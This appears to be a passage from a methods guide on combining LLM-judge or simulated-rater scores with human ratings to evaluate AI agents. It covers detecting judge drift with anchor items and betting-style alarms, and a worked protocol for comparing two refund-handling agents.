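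In the experiments with judges from 2023 and 2024, the value of human labels more than doubled only when the judge was much stronger than the system, with one slight exception. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no helped a little. The theorem still holds for newer judges, but they may not meet its condition, especially where checking work is much easier than doing it. Sampling separately from easy and hard items may save more human labels, though the extra gain in these tests was modest.

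Noise in human ratings also reduces the saving. In the earlier model, people slip on 15 percent of items and have a favourable stable verdict on 80 percent. Even if a simulated rater always predicted the stable verdict correctly, each human rating would be worth about 1.6 human ratings used alone. Simulated raters therefore rarely reduce the number of human ratings needed to a handful. They save more effort when they help a developer find failures or discard weak versions before people see them.

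### Telling a changed agent from a changed rater

These corrections all estimate acceptance for a single period. If the corrected acceptance rate falls the next month, the agent may be worse, or the people rating it may be stricter. If the team reused old human ratings to save money, the fall may also be due to a change in the simulated rater.

Human raters are easiest to compare when their work overlaps. Zhang and Esposito's interview agent seemed to stagnate when a stricter reviewer joined. They recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. The average difference between raters within a batch can't come from a change in the agent, so the team can subtract it before looking at the trend. This works if the team assigns items without regard to difficulty and each rater's strictness stays constant. The team should estimate the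 difference separately for each quality being rated.

People can re-rate anchor items to check their own standards, and the simulated rater can re-score the same items. If its scores have moved relative to the original human verdicts, the simulated rater has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs this comparison with the human verdicts continuously, as an alarm. An LLM judge scores a sample of an AI product's new outputs and, at regular intervals, re-scores one of a fixed set of human-rated anchors. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

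The alarm works like a series of bets. For one quality, such as helpfulness, let $g_i$ be the judge's score on anchor $i$ minus the human rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $g_0$ be its average when monitoring began. Someone who bets one unit that the judge has become stricter has, after $n$ anchors,

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 percent, however often the team checks. A second bet tests for leniency. Five qualities require ten bets, so raising an alarm when any bet reaches 100 units keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10 percent. An ordinary significance test repeated after every anchor gave false alarms in 75 percent of Li's runs in which nothing had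 changed.

A similar alarm goes off when scores on new outputs fall. If only that alarm goes off, the method attributes the fall to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of outputs after the other one, the method attributes the fall to the judge. Waiting longer before deciding reduces the chance of mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the product.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 outputs assembled from two public datasets, using 200 anchors and re-scoring one for every five outputs. In one test, a stricter prompt made the judge harsher. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The anchor alarm went off a median of 370 outputs after the change on chatbot answers and 205 on summaries.

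Half of those runs also contained a real decline in the product, and the method still treats "judge" as the correct verdict for them. Its developer argues that a changed judge can't support any conclusion about the product. That is reasonable, but a team that stopped at this verdict would miss the decline. When the judge had not changed, the method detected a decline in the product in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries.

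The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of anchors. In a test that artificially shifted the judge's scores, the method with 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 outputs, wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 98 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. A team that controls its judge's version can more simply re-score every anchor before switching to a new model or prompt.

### What the corrections cannot recover

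Asking people to re-rate anchors can reveal a shift that all raters share, which overlapping raters can't, but only if people judge old and new work by the same standard. Customers might start to expect instant refunds from a new agent while still judging old transcripts by what was normal then. Their ratings of the anchors would not change, so the new agent would seem to have got worse.

Human ratings also can't correct mistakes that the human raters make. If customers and the simulated rater both believe a false claim that a refund has gone through, the average difference between their ratings on those items is zero. The corrected rate will then accurately predict how often customers approve immediately, but overstate how often they would approve after seeing their accounts.

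When customers have lasting disagreements, as in the example of the chatty agent, there is no single human rate to recover, and the correction will reproduce whichever target the team chose. The corrected average of 62 percent also doesn't identify which refunds are wrong, and the simulated rater's error rate on individual items is still 22 percent.

### A protocol for comparing two agents

Suppose a company uses agent A to answer refund requests by email, and would pay more for agent B if B raised customer acceptance by at least three points. Its team first decides whose acceptance counts and what those people will know. It chooses to show recent customers the reply and what happened to the money, and to ask them whether they would accept the result.

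The team runs both agents in a test environment on the same 10,600 past requests, chosen at random, and the simulated rater judges all 21,200 results. The team then picks 600 of those requests at random, and people judge the results. The choice must not depend on the simulated verdicts, because the sample would then no longer represent the rest. If the agents worked by live chat, real people would have to take part in the conversations for those 600 requests, because human ratings can correct the verdicts on a simulated customer's transcript but not the simulated customer's behaviour.

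The team recruits 120 customers. Each judges five results from each agent in random order, which gives 1,200 verdicts. Each also judges two results that another customer has judged, and these 240 extra verdicts show how much customers disagree. The customers don't see which agent produced a result or what the simulated rater decided. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this draws human labels towards that verdict.

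The results might look like this, with a weight of one half on the simulated verdicts.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated approval, 10,000 requests | 72% | 82% | 10 points |
| Simulated approval, 600 requests | 71% | 80% | 9 points |
| Human acceptance, 600 requests | 61% | 67% | 6 points |
| Corrected acceptance | 61.5% | 68% | 6.5 points |

Because both agents handled the same requests, the uncertainty depends on how often they get different verdicts. If people accept only B's result on 18 percent of requests and only A's on 12 percent, the human difference has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the simulated and human differences have a correlation of 0.5, the correction reduces this to about 1.9. The 95 percent interval for B's lead is then about 2.7 to 10.3 points.

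B is very probably better, but the team can't quite rule out a lead of less than three points. Judging another 600 requests would narrow the margin from 3.8 points either way to about 2.7. The calculation also treats verdicts as independent, although each customer gives several, so the team should calculate the final interval by repeatedly resampling customers rather than individual verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples scientific papers in the same way, because comments on the same paper are related.

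The team keeps 200 of the judged results, half from each agent, as anchors for later comparisons. The simulated rater re-scores all of them whenever its model or prompt changes, and a new group of customers re-rates them every few months. If a quarter of the human verdicts change, the average change has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the re-rating will detect only large shifts in customers' standards.

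The team needs a new random sample of human ratings for every new model, and for any version trained on the simulated rater's verdicts. Otherwise, how often to collect ratings depends on how quickly the agent changes and what each round costs. In Zhang and Esposito's simplified model, the best interval grows with the square root of the cost, so rounds that cost four times as much should come half as often. For their interview agent, it took about five weeks for the uncertainty about its current quality to become as large as the biggest difference they had seen after a deployment. They call that figure imprecise, and another company should estimate its own.

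Fiedler's checklist covers most of what the team should report:

- the raw and corrected rates, the method of correction, and the corrected difference between the agents
- how many results people judged for each agent, and how the team chose them
- the simulated rater's sensitivity and specificity on each agent's work, with intervals
- which sources of uncertainty the main interval covers

The team should add who the raters were, what they knew, how often two of them agreed, and the dates of the ratings. It should also track a measure that doesn't come from the rating form, such as repeat complaints about refunds. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This supported the improvement in their ratings but didn't prove its size.
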